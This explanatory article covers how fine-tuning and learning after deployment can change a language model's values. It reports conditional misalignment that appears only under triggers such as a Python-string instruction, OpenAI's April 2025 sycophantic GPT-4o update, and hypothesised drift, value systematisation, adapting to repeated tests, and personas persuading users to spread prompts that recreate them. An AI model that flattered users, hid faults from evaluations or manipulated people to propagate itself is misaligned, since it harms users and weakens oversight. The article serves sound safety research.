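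A single misalignment score, like a refusal rate, can miss changes in behaviour. The original study used eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of zero on those questions, although discrimination shifted by 0.18. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical rates on the eight questions. In 68% of the pairs, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20 between the two models. The Value Alignment Tax also measures changes beyond the target, but like any such measure it covers only the behaviours someone chose to score.

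### Models that pass the test and fail a reworded one

Even a test of the right behaviour can miss a fault that appears only in certain contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the original eight questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. When the researchers added an instruction to write the answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside a program, the rate rose to 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mixture and 25.0% with 90%.

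The trigger doesn't have to involve code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Good examples may limit a fault to certain contexts without removing it, which matters for developers who use replay or later repairs to protect old values. Dubiński and colleagues tested a repair by training GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. After the largest repair, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the coding instruction was present. The repair had removed most, but not all, of the fault tied to that instruction.

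The remaining cases are rare enough to be hard to find. If they occur in 0.41% of answers, a developer who tests 100 independent answers has a 66% chance of finding none, even with the right trigger. The developer would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Inoculation prompting, one of the objectives that Vennemeyer and colleagues compared, has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code while a system prompt told it to be malicious and evil. This reduced misalignment when the prompt was absent, but some harmless prompts brought it back, including one telling the model to be a direct, honest assistant. In a separate experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, training GPT-4.1 on answers it had written itself lowered misalignment under the inoculation prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. This did not reliably help another model.

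### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest public example of an update that got past a developer's checks is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI had recognised the problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

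A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight of each signal shapes what the model learns. The April update combined several changes that had each looked useful alone, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the influence of the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

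A restraint can fail without anyone removing it. Suppose, for example, that an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 in user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight of main signal | Weight of user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

When user ratings have a weight of 0.3, the honest answer still scores higher, so a test of this change alone would find nothing wrong. If another change shifts a further 0.1 of the weight to user ratings, training begins to favour flattery. The main signal's scores for the two answers stay the same throughout.

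OpenAI says that each of its updates involves new post-training, which starts from a pre-trained model. The April version may therefore have learned flattery from scratch rather than lost a restraint it had already learned. For users the result was the same, because a restraint they had relied on became weaker. A penalty that protects old weights would not have addressed this, since the cause was in the reward. OpenAI gave this explanation after the event and published no experiment in which it removed the new signals one at a time.

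The pre-release checks missed the sycophancy for different reasons. Results on fixed datasets, including tests of behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users, and none of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's written guidelines explicitly discouraged it. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but that trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in a trial too, so their approval was weak evidence that the model still avoided flattery.

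Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the measured results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy to the release process, to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, and to give more weight to testers' judgement even when measurements are positive.

### When a model keeps learning after release

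OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because each version was a fixed set of weights. A system that updates its weights while people use it has no fixed version to restore unless the developer saves copies. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* described this kind of learning as still some way off for the most advanced models, so most of what follows is argument rather than experimental evidence.

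A 2026 sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, considers how such learning could change a model's values. Its third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this could happen.

Developers would lose control over the training data. Before release, they can remove examples that reward dishonesty and add examples that teach good conduct. After release, the model would learn from whatever work its users give it, and training would favour whatever succeeds at that work. The post compares this with people who bill by the hour and become less honest about how they spend their time. Experiments on emergent misalignment support part of this argument by showing that narrow data can have broad effects that are hard to predict, but they don't show how often ordinary work would provide such data.

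A model might also revise its values by thinking about them. An assistant that notices a conflict between helpfulness and honesty might rank one above the other, then save that decision for later use. The post describes a related process, value systematisation, in which an agent comes to see its values as cases of one simpler value, as a person might move from everyday morality to utilitarianism. This could improve the agent's judgement or lead it to conclusions that almost everyone would reject. The post gives reasons to expect such reflection but no experiment demonstrating it, and acknowledges that other researchers disagree.

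Finally, values could spread between copies of a model that share a memory or weight updates. Direct spread through shared memory is a prediction, and the existing evidence is indirect and informal. It includes reports of chatbot personas that persuaded users to post prompts that others could use to recreate them.

Learning after release would also make old test results less informative. The Oxford post describes a hypothetical coding assistant that refuses to write malware and learns from its users' reactions. Some users who object to a refusal are security professionals with a legitimate reason, and they are pleased when the assistant complies. Over thousands of conversations, it could become less likely to refuse, even without an attack or harmful intent.

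An assistant's values could change too slowly for a daily test to detect. Suppose the assistant starts by refusing 99% of malware requests, and each day's learning lowers the log-odds of a refusal by 0.02. On the first day the refusal rate falls by only 0.02 percentage points. Even in the sixth month it falls by less than 0.4 points a day, which is fewer than two requests in a test of 440. After 180 days the assistant refuses only 73% of the time. A developer who compared each day's model with the previous day's would probably see only noise, but comparing it with the released version would reveal the decline.

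Running the full set of tests every day would be expensive and could make the tests less useful. Chan warns in *What happens after we solve continual learning?* that a model might adapt to repeated tests, especially if the results feed back into its training. Testing a new copy would miss the effects of the months of experience that may have changed the deployed model. Developers could give the copy an artificial memory of the same size, but the Alignment Forum post argues that they would struggle to reproduce the chains of events that real use creates.

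### Remedies for a changing model

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests, as one possibility, repeating small amounts of character training, which teaches a model a stable set of traits. The post cites a protocol by Jackson and colleagues (2026) in which a model receives a little of this training each day before it returns to use. The post reports no test of this approach on a system that learns from real users.

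Related experiments are somewhat encouraging. Ung and colleagues restored most of the lost accuracy on safety tasks with 5% of the original data, and Guo and colleagues restored refusals with as few as ten examples. But each experiment tested a single repair and measured the same behaviour that the repair taught. The results on conditional misalignment suggest that a daily dose could keep a model well behaved on familiar questions while a fault survived elsewhere, so a developer would need to vary both the doses and the tests.

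Another suggestion is to leave the model's weights alone and store what it learns in readable notes that it consults. Alignment training would then stay intact in the weights, and a person or another model could read the notes, correct them or delete a harmful one. By contrast, nobody knows how to reliably remove one harmful lesson from the weights. Even with fixed weights, a prompt alone can shift the values a model expresses, so a developer would have to test the model together with its notes. According to the post, text is also easy to copy, so an unwanted set of values could spread more easily in this form. Some researchers doubt that notes can hold everything a model would need for the hardest kinds of learning.

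The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limiting how far a model may drift from the version that passed its tests and evaluating it again whenever it reaches the limit. It also proposes keeping detailed logs of what the model has learned. Its post presents these as ideas that still need development. A drift limit needs a measure of distance, and KL divergence is an imperfect one, since models with similar KL divergences had different attack success rates.

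Chan suggests a check that needs fewer resources, called metamorphic testing, in which the tester changes a detail that shouldn't affect the answer and looks for a difference. For example, a model that refuses to help with fraud should still refuse when the user asks for the reply as a Python string. Such a test would have exposed the models that seemed well behaved until Dubiński and colleagues added their coding instruction. It also works when nobody has written down the correct answer, which is useful if norms are changing. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied these tests to continual learning and that they are unlikely to be enough alone. They would also miss a model that has become worse in the same way under every wording, so a developer would still have to compare the updated model with the version first released.
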